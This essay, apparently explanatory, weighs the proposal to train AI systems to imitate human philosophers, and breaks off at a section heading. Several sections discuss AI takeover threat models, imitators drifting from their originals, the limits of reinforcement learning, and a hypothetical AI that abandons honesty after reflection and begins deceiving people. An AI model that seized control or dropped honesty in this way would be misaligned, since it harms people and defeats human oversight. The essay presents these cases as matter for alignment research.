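# Imitating human philosophers as a cautious way to delegate philosophy to AI

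## What is the proposal to imitate philosophers?

One proposed way to delegate philosophy to AI is to train a system to reproduce how particular people reason about philosophy, then run it faster than a person can think, or in many copies at once. Speed matters because decisions about powerful AI may depend on questions in ethics, consciousness and decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) that philosophers have not yet settled. One such question is how to tell persuasion from manipulation. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), expects advanced AI systems to become far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser at predicting and controlling how people respond to them. They will then have to draw this distinction in situations no human has faced. Often they will be unable to ask the person involved, who could not follow the situation or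 whose answer would be decided by the wording of the question. Carlsmith worries about philosophical mistakes that become permanent, for instance in early decisions about space colonisation. He does not hold that humanity must settle all of philosophy beforehand, since people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on.

Nobody can state a method that reliably settles philosophical questions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the problem for more than a decade, describes philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. A proof ends a dispute in mathematics, but philosophical arguments and counterarguments can go on for centuries, and the participants never know whether their current answer is final. The philosopher Timothy Williamson instead regards philosophy as one science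 among others, with methods not starkly different from theirs. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, on that view, an AI able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, though its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. One reply points out that mathematics has logic and set theory as formal accounts of its reasoning, however imperfect, while philosophy has nothing remotely similar.

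### Dai's three approaches

Dai sorted the possible responses in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). The essay concerns an AI powerful enough to take over the universe, whose philosophical mistakes would therefore be permanent. Such an AI would need answers in most of philosophy. It would need a full moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics, as well as answers in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics.

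The builders could solve all these problems themselves and write the solutions into the AI. Dai calls this "Normative AI", and objects that the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI will face. Alternatively, they could work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good, until they understood it well enough to specify "doing philosophy" as an algorithm. Dai thought this "White-Box Metaphilosophical AI" might be the most promising route, mainly because so few people had tried it. Ten years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai reported little progress and said almost no one else was working on it.

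The remaining option is "Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI", in which the AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve philosophical problems, and the builders never learn what doing philosophy consists of. Imitation belongs in this group because its builders need examples of philosophers at work, not a theory of philosophy. The person or group whose reasoning they copy is the original, and the resulting system is the imitation.

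Dai objected to black boxes because people cannot easily test or debug something they do not understand. The designs under discussion, including one by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also seemed to require an AI of superhuman power before any philosophy got done, which ruled out safe testing. A commenter on the essay suggested waiting for brain emulation and making a research team of emulated philosophers part of the AI's goal. The black box would then contain only people, whom engineers could test in ordinary ways while developing the technology. Dai replied that cruder emulations, or AI with a brain-inspired design, would probably arrive before faithful emulations. The 2019 essay therefore considers training a machine-learning model on the observable behaviour of philosophers, which does not depend on scanning brains.

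### An example: one vote or many?

If some digital minds deserve the same rights as human beings and can copy themselves, it is unclear whether every copy should get a vote. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft*, imagines a wealthy AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. Each duplicate seems to deserve the same rights as the original, but if all of them vote, anyone rich enough can buy the result. A seven-year waiting period would still end in political chaos after a few election cycles. A limit of one duplication a year would still let the population double annually and grow a thousandfold in a decade. Schwitzgebel suggests designing AI persons with humanlike costs and delays in reproduction so that they fit existing institutions, though he grants that they might find this needlessly restrictive. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions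 Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds.

The rule of one person, one vote developed among people who cannot copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom observed in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. Moving from humans to digital minds is an example of distributional shift, a change that presents a system or a person with cases unlike those it learned from. Machine-learning systems tend to handle such cases badly. Dai suggested in a 2019 essay that humans have a partial remedy, because they sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused, and stop to reason instead of applying the old rule.

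Much of that reasoning involves adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other. A philosopher might start from the principle that every person has a vote, apply it to the million duplicates, and find the outcome absurd. The philosopher could then change the principle, perhaps so that copies share a single vote, and test the new version on further cases, such as two copies who separated twenty years ago and now have different jobs and families. Or the philosopher might keep the principle and decide that the outcome is not absurd after all. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which principles and judgements about cases fit together. Two careful people can reach different equilibria from the same starting point, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which of them extended the old concepts correctly.

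### Copying a reasoner or searching for the best answer

Imitation learning trains a system to predict and reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour, with no separate goal to maximise. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), discuss it as predicting what actions a human would take. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act in whatever way scores well on a reward. Chess programs show the difference. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) contrasts AlphaZero, which aims at the best move, with Maia-2, which was trained to predict the move a human of a given strength would make. If most players at that level blunder in some position, Maia-2 should predict the blunder.

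*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clear case of reinforcement learning with language models. The company's researchers gave a model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers in a set format, without constraining the content of its reasoning. They skipped the usual stage of training on human worked examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. DeepSeek later passed the finished model's abilities on to smaller models by distillation, a form of imitation in which a fast model is trained to reproduce the output of a slower process.

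Asked the voting question, a good imitation of Schwitzgebel gives the answer he would give, including his hesitations, and Schwitzgebel can read it and object. A good imitation of Bostrom may well answer differently. Training that rewards only the best answer doesn't push an AI to resemble either man, and the AI might find an argument that neither would have thought of. The difficulty is deciding which answers to reward, because no rule can check an answer about votes the way DeepSeek's rules could check the answer to a competition problem.

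Some proposals try to supply the missing standard. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog describes a process in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. The same essay reports Carl Shulman's plan to train several superintelligent systems with different habits of reasoning, see which habits do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those habits on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that habits which work in physics or forecasting might not carry over. Neither plan requires the AI to agree with any particular person. Imitation replaces a question whose answer nobody can check with the factual question of what a given philosopher would have concluded. People can sometimes look up that answer, and the cautious case for imitation starts from there. The philosopher's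 conclusion may be wrong, though, and the AI would then repeat the mistake.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Amadeus* (2026), Hanna built models of eight chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, and used the chess engine Stockfish to make the models less likely to play poor moves during games. Philosophy has no equivalent of Stockfish, so a builder of imitation philosophers could not filter their output in the same way.

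### Three choices in any version of the proposal

Proposals to imitate philosophers can differ greatly in who is copied, how the copy is made, and what is scaled up afterward.

The AI could imitate one philosopher or a group. Carlsmith treats "whose version of philosophy?" as the same kind of question as "aligned to whom?", and assumes only that the answer is some human or set of humans. Cole Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), wants each system to be aligned to a single person, and rejects the idea of "human values" that everyone shares. Imitating only one philosopher looks risky, because philosophers disagree about nearly everything and each has blind spots. Imitating a group would include their disagreements, but the AI would have to reproduce how the members argue with one another as well as how each one thinks.

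The most literal way to copy a philosopher is brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* summarises the views of several people, one of whom expects an aligned AI to develop this technology quickly and then defer to the emulated humans on philosophical questions. The other methods train a model on the philosopher's behaviour. Books and papers already exist but mostly show finished arguments. Recorded reasoning, such as drafts, conversations and thinking aloud, shows more of the process but is much scarcer. Carlsmith would prefer examples of people having to extend a principle to a live case over the theoretical argument of most academic papers. Wyeth would add measurements of the person's brain activity, with a delay that grows during training so that the system has to predict the person's choice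 instead of reading it from the measurements. Good philosophical writing is rare and nobody can produce much more of it quickly, a problem that Dai raised in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) and that affects every method relying on text or recordings.

Operators can run the imitation faster, run more copies of it, or both. An imitation that runs a hundred times faster than the person it imitates does a year of thinking in under four days, and each idea can build on all the earlier ones. A thousand copies that run for one day at human speed do nearly three years of thinking in total, but no single train of thought lasts longer than a day unless the copies pass on their work. Amplification, which Christiano developed, combines many calls to a system to answer harder questions than one call can.

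Copies can also vote among themselves. Schwitzgebel recounts an idea from the economist Robin Hanson in which a person who cannot decide makes a thousand digital duplicates, gives them information and time to think, and adopts the conclusion that nine hundred of them reach. Their agreement is good evidence of what the person would have decided after long thought, but much weaker evidence that the decision is right, because all thousand began with the same assumptions.

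### Fidelity and drift

Fidelity is how closely an imitation matches its original, including on questions the original has never faced. No single measure captures it. Hanna withheld all 1,609 recorded games that the eight chess players had played against one another, trained each player's model only on games against outsiders, and then had the models play each other. One training method brought the pattern of wins, draws and losses closer to the real games but helped less with the openings. The other matched the players' openings much better but barely changed the results. An imitation philosopher could likewise reproduce someone's favourite arguments and still reach different verdicts. Fidelity is also limited because people are not perfectly consistent. Hanna cites work in which Park and colleagues modelled 1,052 real people from interviews and surveys. On survey questions the models had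 not seen, they matched the participants' answers 86% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

Drift is a growing divergence between what an imitation concludes and what the person it imitates would have concluded after the same amount of thought. An imitation can change its mind without drifting. Suppose an imitation of Schwitzgebel thinks for the equivalent of ten years and decides that all copies of a mind should share one vote. If ten more years of reflection would have led Schwitzgebel to the same view, the imitation has not drifted. According to *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, the model is safe only if it keeps acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long runs. Wyeth expects even a brain emulation to drift from its original unless someone works to prevent it.

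The proposal therefore depends partly on whether the copy stays true to the philosopher, and Dai's 2019 essay explains why this is hard to determine. Some of what shapes a philosopher's next thought never appears in their speech or writing, so a model may fail to learn it. And without an understanding of how philosophy works, nobody has a good way to tell whether a model that agrees with the philosopher today will eventually settle on different answers.

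The person being imitated may also not be good enough at philosophy. Dai thinks that a single person has little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical problems, even after a lifetime of work. A perfect imitation of that person would have more time but the same faults. It would do better only if it also had the processes by which people, alone and as a community, find and abandon philosophical mistakes, and if those processes still worked at high speed among copies of the same mind.

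## Why would imitation be the cautious choice?

An AI that imitates human philosophers will repeat their mistakes, so imitation is the cautious choice only if the alternatives are riskier. There are three independent arguments that they are. The first starts from the fact that nobody knows what makes philosophy go well, the second from the possibility that some philosophical answers depend on how humans reflect, and the third from the limits of what humans have done.

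### Keeping a process that nobody understands

According to the unknown-method argument, an AI should keep the human process of doing philosophy until people understand it well enough to change it safely. Human philosophers have made some progress, but nobody can say which features of their reasoning produced it. Anyone who redesigns the process may therefore drop one of those features without noticing, since philosophy has no test that would reveal the loss.

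Bentham's Bulldog gives examples of progress in philosophy, though not everyone would grant that there is any. Philosophers today plausibly know that the right action is not always the one that leads to the highest average welfare. They also plausibly know that logical positivism is false (roughly, the view that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or open to empirical test), although serious thinkers once believed it. Humans gained such knowledge as a by-product of evolution selecting for a general ability to reason. Bentham's Bulldog finds this encouraging for AI in general, because builders could mimic whatever gives humans this knowledge and then aim at philosophical skill directly. But to aim at the skill, builders need some way to recognise it, and they lack one if nobody knows what good philosophy consists of.

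People understand how science works better than they understand how philosophy works. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* mentions Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data that considers every computable explanation and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can run it in full, but it is at least a formal account of scientific inference. The commenter thinks that people's better understanding of science and mathematics explains why they make faster progress in those subjects and why AI has improved more in them.

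Conscious experience might be one of the parts that a redesign would lose. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that an AI unable to feel pleasure or pain could not see why pleasure is desirable and pain is not, but replies that AI systems pick up many human intuitions from human data, and that people could build conscious AIs if philosophy requires them. An imitation would certainly reproduce the original philosopher's judgement that pointless agony is bad. It is much less clear whether, without the feeling behind that judgement, it would extend the judgement sensibly to unfamiliar minds.

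That uncertainty exposes the argument's main weakness. The argument is for keeping a process, but a model that learns from someone's books and conversations keeps only the visible results. If builders can't say which parts of the process matter, they can't check that their copy contains them. The argument therefore supports brain emulation more strongly than training on text. It also supports copying a group more strongly than copying one person, because philosophers abandoned logical positivism through decades of arguing with one another.

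### Answers that depend on who is reflecting

Suppose someone has to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People could extend their existing moral practices to this case in several ways, and Carlsmith doubts that exactly one of them is correct. He starts from the premise that some philosophical questions, especially in ethics, may have no answer independent of how people reflect. People still care which answer they reach. The way of reflecting they would endorse is complicated and specific to human psychology, and even the people who use it do not understand it well. An AI that reflected differently could therefore reason without error and still reach conclusions that people would reject. Carlsmith concludes that AI systems should do "human-like philosophy", meaning the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection.

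He compares teaching this to acculturation. All rational beings might converge on the same mathematics but not on the same ethics. He suspects this applies outside ethics too. When our scientific picture of the world changes, there may be no fact about whether an old concept still applies, only a human tendency to keep it or drop it.

If somebody worked out how philosophy succeeds, the unknown-method argument would no longer apply, but Carlsmith's still would. He thinks the human way of reflecting is part of what makes an answer acceptable, whether or not anyone understands how that reflection works.

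Carlsmith allows the imitation to be inexact. He imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", a concept that mostly overlaps with honesty, and has it extend that concept through "schmilosophy", a practice that mostly overlaps with philosophy. Such an AI could still be honest in every case that matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest. An AI that uses a concept only to regulate its behaviour, without trying to maximise anything, is also less likely to end up in the strange cases where honesty and schmonesty differ. Some of those cases matter less because they are strange. For example, someone who values life need not care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a simple computer program counts as alive.

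This tolerance shrinks when a borderline case has very high stakes. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, which is urgent because people will already be working with AIs that can manipulate them while they are still trying to make AI more human-like.

Carlsmith also separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. The capability will probably arrive by default, since a superintelligence would be better than people at working out how humans would extend their ethics to a new case. Getting the AI to reason that way when it acts is harder. Ethics never provides the kind of feedback that forecasting does, where people eventually learn whether they were right and training can use old forecasts. Training on other subjects may also instil ways of reasoning that any intelligent being would find useful, and human ethical reflection may not be among them, though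 he is unsure how much this matters. In one of his examples, an AI starts out committed to honesty, reflects, decides that the value is misguided, and begins deceiving people.

Pure imitation partly solves the disposition problem. An ordinary AI could know how a philosopher would reason and then reason differently, but an imitation's only task is to respond as the philosopher would. Carlsmith would train on excellent human examples, but he would also have strong philosophers grade the AI's reasoning, use AI help to grade work that humans cannot assess alone, and study how AI systems behave when they can reflect on their own views. His argument is a reason to want human-like results, and imitation is one way to pursue them.

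The strength of the case for imitation also depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes two possibilities. If there are facts about how people should turn vague and conflicting attitudes into definite preferences, a copy of a person might be unable to discover them, or might not care to look. If there are no such facts, running the copy may be the only way to find out what the person would want. The commenter thinks nobody should base a safety plan on either assumption, because philosophers are unlikely to settle the matter in time. Wyeth replies that the plan needs only some of the copies to work out what they ought to want.

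### Behaviour that no human has shown

Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, are concerned with human extinction and not with philosophy. Their basic argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
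4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitation learner will probably not cause human extinction.

Reinforcement learners lack this protection because their training pushes them to be as competent as possible rather than human-like. A reinforcement learner might fully understand what people want and still choose whatever earns the most reward.

Cohen and Hutter rebut six objections, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator taking over and pursuing its own ends. One objection, which they trace to a 2019 post by David Krueger, is that learning systems favour simple explanations of their data, and "accomplish X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". If the people in the training data pursued some goal very well, the system might learn to pursue it optimally. The optimal way to guarantee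 almost any goal may be to take control of humanity and direct every available resource to that goal.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to explain its whole dataset, and the hypothesis that people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones would be a cumbersome explanation. Nobody could build a dataset of purely optimal actions either, because humans cannot recognise them. And no human has ever behaved optimally in the relevant sense. An author may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but that is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. The rebuttal is persuasive about takeover, but it implies a drawback for philosophy, since a learner that explains all of a philosopher's work will reproduce the weak arguments along with the strong ones.

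Premise 4 is open to doubt. Wyeth thinks some form of imitation learning must be safe but suspects imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default. The worry comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares the imitator to an alien actress who must be smarter than the person she plays. Producing one plausible action takes no more intelligence than the person has. During training, though, the system must assign a probability to each possible action, which can require working through many responses the person might have given. A system that can do this may be smarter than the person and behave differently from them in new situations.

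Wyeth would add brain measurements to the training data to make the human's next action easier to predict. Recent measurements nearly determine that action, so predicting it should take little more work than simulating it. Wyeth would also train the imitator from scratch instead of adapting a huge existing model, so that it would probably not begin much smarter than the human even if the other precautions failed.

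Premise 1 has a different problem. No human has taken control of humanity, but no human has ever had the means, so an imitator has no examples to copy of what people do with that much power. The argument then depends on premise 2, which is a guess about circumstances that nobody has experienced. The guess is plausible, since hardly anyone wants their own family dead, but it rules out only extinction, not a ruler who keeps everyone alive under a permanent tyranny.

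Defenders can answer that most people stop wanting more wealth or power at some point, that humans usually gain power gradually, and that the many imitations could restrain one another. Still, plenty of people do seek power. The proposal to imitate philosophers also depends on operators speeding up and multiplying the imitations, which makes them less safe if they are safe mainly because they are no more powerful than people.

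The safety of imitation also depends on who is copied. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay recalls a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and argues that a perfect copy of such a person would be as dangerous as a hostile AI. Wyeth expects that if builders copied many people, the decent copies would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Builders could try to choose philosophers of good character, but nobody has seen how any of them would behave if they were copied a thousand times and could think a hundred times faster than other people.

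### Asking the original when unsure

The idea of bounded behaviour also has a mathematical version. Earlier theoretical work on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, so the imitator could begin afresh after a mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption and presents an imitator that keeps learning from its demonstrator while it acts.

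The imitator considers many possible models of the demonstrator and updates the probability, or weight, it gives each one whenever the demonstrator acts. It uses only the models with the most weight. A parameter α sets the cut-off: a model is kept if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator takes each available action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

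Suppose two models of a philosopher remain. One gives a 70% chance that she will accept an argument and a 30% chance that she will reject it, and the other gives 50% to each. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it, so it accepts 50% of the time, rejects 30% of the time, and asks her the remaining 20% of the time. If any remaining model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

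Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always acting, its probability stays below a calculable limit when the imitator acts instead. They also proved that the imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. They illustrated the design with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits after clear evidence that the recommendations no longer match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a recommendation was needed, and no client ever quit.

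A philosopher is much harder to model than this travel agent. The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator starts with, and the programmers have to estimate that model's initial weight to set α. The demonstrator also has to remain available. An imitation running a hundred times faster than the philosopher would have to wait each time it asked a question. It would probably ask most often about unfamiliar problems, which are the ones people most want it to solve.

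Leading language models are not pure imitators, so neither the informal argument nor the theorem applies to them directly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe such models as reinforcement learners that are penalised for departing from a purely predictive base model, which is supposed to keep them close to human behaviour. They showed mathematically that this penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person, meaning one that spreads its probability over many hypotheses about that person. Present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly, but the paper's experiment with training a language model by reinforcement gave some evidence that the result matters in practice.

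A predictor facing an unfamiliar situation has to assign some probability to odd actions, so a system seeking reward can take those actions with little penalty. In the 2021 design, by contrast, disagreement between models makes the imitator less likely to act. Using reinforcement learning to make an imitation philosopher sharper may therefore not preserve the safety of the original imitation.

### Values that come with the copy

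An AI that serves a person needs to know what the person values, and something must also make it act on that knowledge. Alignment researchers call that something a pointer to the person's values, and it is surprisingly hard to build. Wyeth argues that imitation doesn't need one. A faithful model of a person weighs considerations as the person does, so running the model means acting on the person's values, without anyone having to locate those values in the model. In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth grants that a pointer to a person is probably much simpler than a full model of that person. But imitation learning offers a way to build the model, and Wyeth knows of no comparable way to build the pointer.

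Wyeth also thinks a person's values may be about as complicated as their mind. If so, an AI that tried to infer someone's preferences by observation would need an ever more detailed model of that person, and if it succeeded it would contain something close to an emulation anyway.

The argument depends on the imitation being faithful, and later experience could make even an initially perfect copy less so. The argument is also weaker for values that refer to the person who holds them. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if someone else solved them. A copy with the same desire might want to solve the problems itself. This is less serious for philosophy than for a personal assistant, because the answer to a question such as whether copied minds should vote doesn't usually depend on which copy is answering. The problem would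 matter if the copies were deciding on their own rights.

Wyeth also expects imitation to use computing power less efficiently than training a massive model and then applying reinforcement learning, perhaps by much more than a constant factor. A developer who chooses imitation may therefore lose to a less careful competitor, unless governments restrain the competitor or the imitations find a safe way to improve themselves.

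### Choosing methods by their results

Carl Shulman's plan, which he explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, directly answers the unknown-method argument. Even if people don't know why a way of reasoning works, they can measure how well it works on questions with known answers. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side. They would have AI systems follow different sets of rules and compare their accuracy on such questions. They would prefer a small set of simple rules, since a huge set could contain the desired answers in disguise. They would then train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the AI could no longer do so. They would extend the method to philosophy only after that.

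Shulman gives evidence from science that a single rule can make a large difference. Perhaps half of the results published in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before any data is collected, and those results hold up about as well as they should. For harder questions, Shulman suggests tests such as asking whether a method could have predicted quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. He acknowledges that there are few independent historical tests, and that an AI trained on the answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about nuclear weapons.

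The plan could also help correct moral mistakes, because these often rest on factual ones. Shulman recalls people who argued for keeping women out of certain professions on the ground that women did not want to enter them. If that were true, there would have been no need to keep them out. An AI that was good only at facts and logic would have caught this error without a new theory of justice.

But many philosophical disagreements persist even when everyone agrees on the facts. Bentham's Bulldog describes versions of the plan in which the competing AI systems give different weight to intuitions, or make different trade-offs between simplicity and fit with the data, and concedes that reaching the right moral view may require the right starting intuitions, which good methods might not supply. Carlsmith's contingency argument adds to the difficulty, because two AI systems could forecast equally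 well and still extend the concept of manipulation differently, and we couldn't use a test with known answers to choose between them. Shulman's plan is therefore most convincing if philosophical questions have objective answers, which Carlsmith suspects is not the case in parts of ethics.

### Letting each generation grade the next

In the grading ladder, human philosophers grade AI systems, the best systems grade their successors, and the process repeats. It relies on the observation that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, though very few could have done it themselves. Builders could run several ladders separately and place more trust in the conclusions the ladders have in common.

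The graders could go wrong without anyone noticing. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle advanced AI, contrasts forecasting, where accuracy is fairly easy to measure, with clarifying concepts, where it is hard to tell a clarifying answer from a merely satisfying one. If human graders sometimes confuse the two, the AI systems they select may be slightly better at satisfying graders, and those systems then choose the next generation. Convergence between ladders would not reveal a weakness that all the human graders shared.

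Bentham's Bulldog also raises the possibility that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers. In that case, greater competence would never lead them to agree. An imitation at least stays close to a philosopher whom people can question, while an AI far up a ladder of increasingly competent AIs has been approved only by the AIs below it.

### Is philosophy a special case?

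Both rival plans look better if philosophy resembles the subjects at which AI already excels. As *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* reconstructs his position, Williamson holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. On this view, philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and theoretical physics may be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophy also advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than through isolated visions. If that is right, many AI instances could work on its subproblems in parallel.

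Williamson usually takes a supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences and tries to show that it misdescribes one or the other, or doesn't amount to much. One commenter proposes a difference that is hard to dismiss in this way. Geometers define points and lines and then prove theorems about them, while philosophers have to keep using their basic categories to ask whether those categories are the right ones. Another commenter replies that other sciences also understand the world through concepts, so the difference may only be one of degree.

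By late 2026, AI had solved famous problems in mathematics that had been open for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs step by step.

The mathematical results give the rivals some support. AI can evidently do original work in a subject that doesn't rely on experiments, and Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to move quickly partly because philosophers rarely need a laboratory. If Williamson is right, AI should soon produce comparable results in philosophy, and a lasting failure to do so would count against him. But no program can check a philosophical argument, such as one about whether copied minds should vote, the way it can check a proof, because people dispute the premises as well as the logic. The mathematical results also don't address Carlsmith's main concern. He already expected advanced AI to become capable of philosophy, and we can't tell from a mathematical proof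 how the AI that wrote it would extend the concept of manipulation to new cases.

### Avoiding catastrophe and doing good philosophy

The argument from bounded behaviour is the only one of the three arguments for imitation that comes with a theorem, and it has the least to do with philosophy. Cohen and Hutter argue that good imitators of humans will probably not cause extinction, but an imitation of a mediocre philosopher would meet that standard as well as an imitation of a great one. The 2021 theorem limits the probability of events that would be unlikely with the human in charge, so it doesn't cover philosophical errors, which humans make constantly.

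Carlsmith draws a related distinction between keeping AI from going rogue and getting it to perform its tasks well. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that killing and lying about one's motives are bad, so an AI that resembles humans only fairly crudely might still avoid much of the worst behaviour. Deciding how to govern the settlement of space requires far more philosophical sophistication, and an AI with no hostile intentions could still make a permanent mistake. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even AIs somewhat better than the best living philosophers would probably miss most of the value the future could hold, because philosophers are still so far from agreeing on the questions that determine that value.

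People who favour imitation disagree about how much this matters. In the discussion under Wyeth's essay, a commenter fears that copied humans who controlled whole galaxies might do terrible things with them or waste them. Wyeth shares the fear of terrible outcomes but worries much less about losing 10 or 20 per cent of what the future could offer, and considers preventing extinction the urgent task. Wyeth would choose the first people to copy partly for their philosophical competence. The commenter replies that this group would be unrepresentative, because philosophically competent people tend to be atheists and few of the copies would represent religious people.

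People choosing which philosophers to imitate, however careful they are, can only use the standards of their own time. Shulman mentions the scholars who lived on royal money and wrote defences of the divine right of kings. A faithful imitation of one of them would probably not threaten human survival, but it would still defend the divine right of kings.

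## How does amplification build on imitation?

Amplification is meant to get the results of long reflection from an imitation that, on any single question, reasons only as well as the person it copies. For example, a scholar who defended the divine right of kings might have changed his mind after a thousand years of thought, with good colleagues to argue against him. Christiano's first attempt at amplification, in 2012, involved no training on anyone's behaviour.

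### A goal that takes ages to work out

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write down a precise goal for a powerful AI without first solving moral philosophy. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what to value instead of a finished set of values. Christiano's method starts from a mathematical description of one person's brain and supposes that this person can use a computer with unlimited speed and memory for as long as they like. The process ends by outputting a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The simulated person decides what the number depends on. For example, they might simulate the AI, watch how it behaves and score it.

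Christiano summarised the proposal for discussion in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. He argued that while catastrophe threatens, people should focus on avoiding death and leave as much philosophy as they can to someone with more time. He didn't want anyone to run an AI with the proposed goal as it stood. He thought the proposal was useful because it was precise enough for critics to object to particular steps.

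*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves all the hard work to simulated people without explaining how they would do it. Its alternative is to discover the human decision procedure through neuroscience, idealise that procedure by its own standards, and give the AI the result. That requires a theory of how to idealise a way of thinking, which nobody has. Christiano is more comfortable with delegation, and writes in *Indirect decision theory* that he is not yet convinced that people can't leave even decision theory to an AI.

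Other critics worried that the simulated person might become bored or resentful after ten years in a box. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first build a pleasant place to work and a community to work with. But then the outcome might depend heavily on their earliest choices, and they would have to organise a society while keeping their own values from shifting. Christiano also pointed out that anyone who had infinitely powerful computers would realise that their situation was hypothetical, and might start to care more about hypothetical people. If human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the people outside.

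Dai objected in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* that an AI of this kind must become superhumanly powerful before it has any philosophical answers, so nobody can test it safely. In Christiano's design, the power has to come first because the AI needs enough computing resources to run the simulation. Until then, it would be pursuing a goal it could not evaluate, and it is unclear what would stop it from causing a disaster.

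One answer, from the discussion of Christiano's summary, is that the AI only has to make good guesses about the simulation's result, without running it. People can already guess that the simulated person would object to torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people do could guess it too. A critic responded with a variation in which the builders define the goal using a scrambled code, and recovering the brain data from it takes an enormous search. People would still expect the simulated person to object to torture, because they know what people are like, but the AI could not work this out from the definition. A defender suggested that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with little computing power could build a usable model of a human being, and asked how anyone would answer its questions without a formal definition of torture.

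The commenter on Dai's essay who wanted to make emulated philosophers part of the AI's goal gave a different answer. The AI would only have to protect the program running the philosophers and act on its output, without producing any philosophy itself. Engineers could check that it does this under controlled conditions, using simpler programs they fully understand. The AI would use its power to keep outside dangers away while the philosophers took their time. This is a good answer if faithful brain emulation comes first, which Dai thought unlikely.

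Dai's objection is much weaker against language models. They learn from human writing before anyone gives them power, so some philosophical ability comes early. Developers can ask a model about votes for copied minds, compare its answer with a philosopher's, and discard the model if it does badly. The critic's worry about torture also mostly disappears, since a system that predicts human text well must already be able to predict fairly well what people object to. But tests of a model with ordinary ability cover questions that people can assess, and amplification is meant to go beyond those. Developers could also use reinforcement learning to make a model far better at acquiring resources than at philosophy, which would bring back the order of events that Dai feared.

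### Humans Consulting HCH

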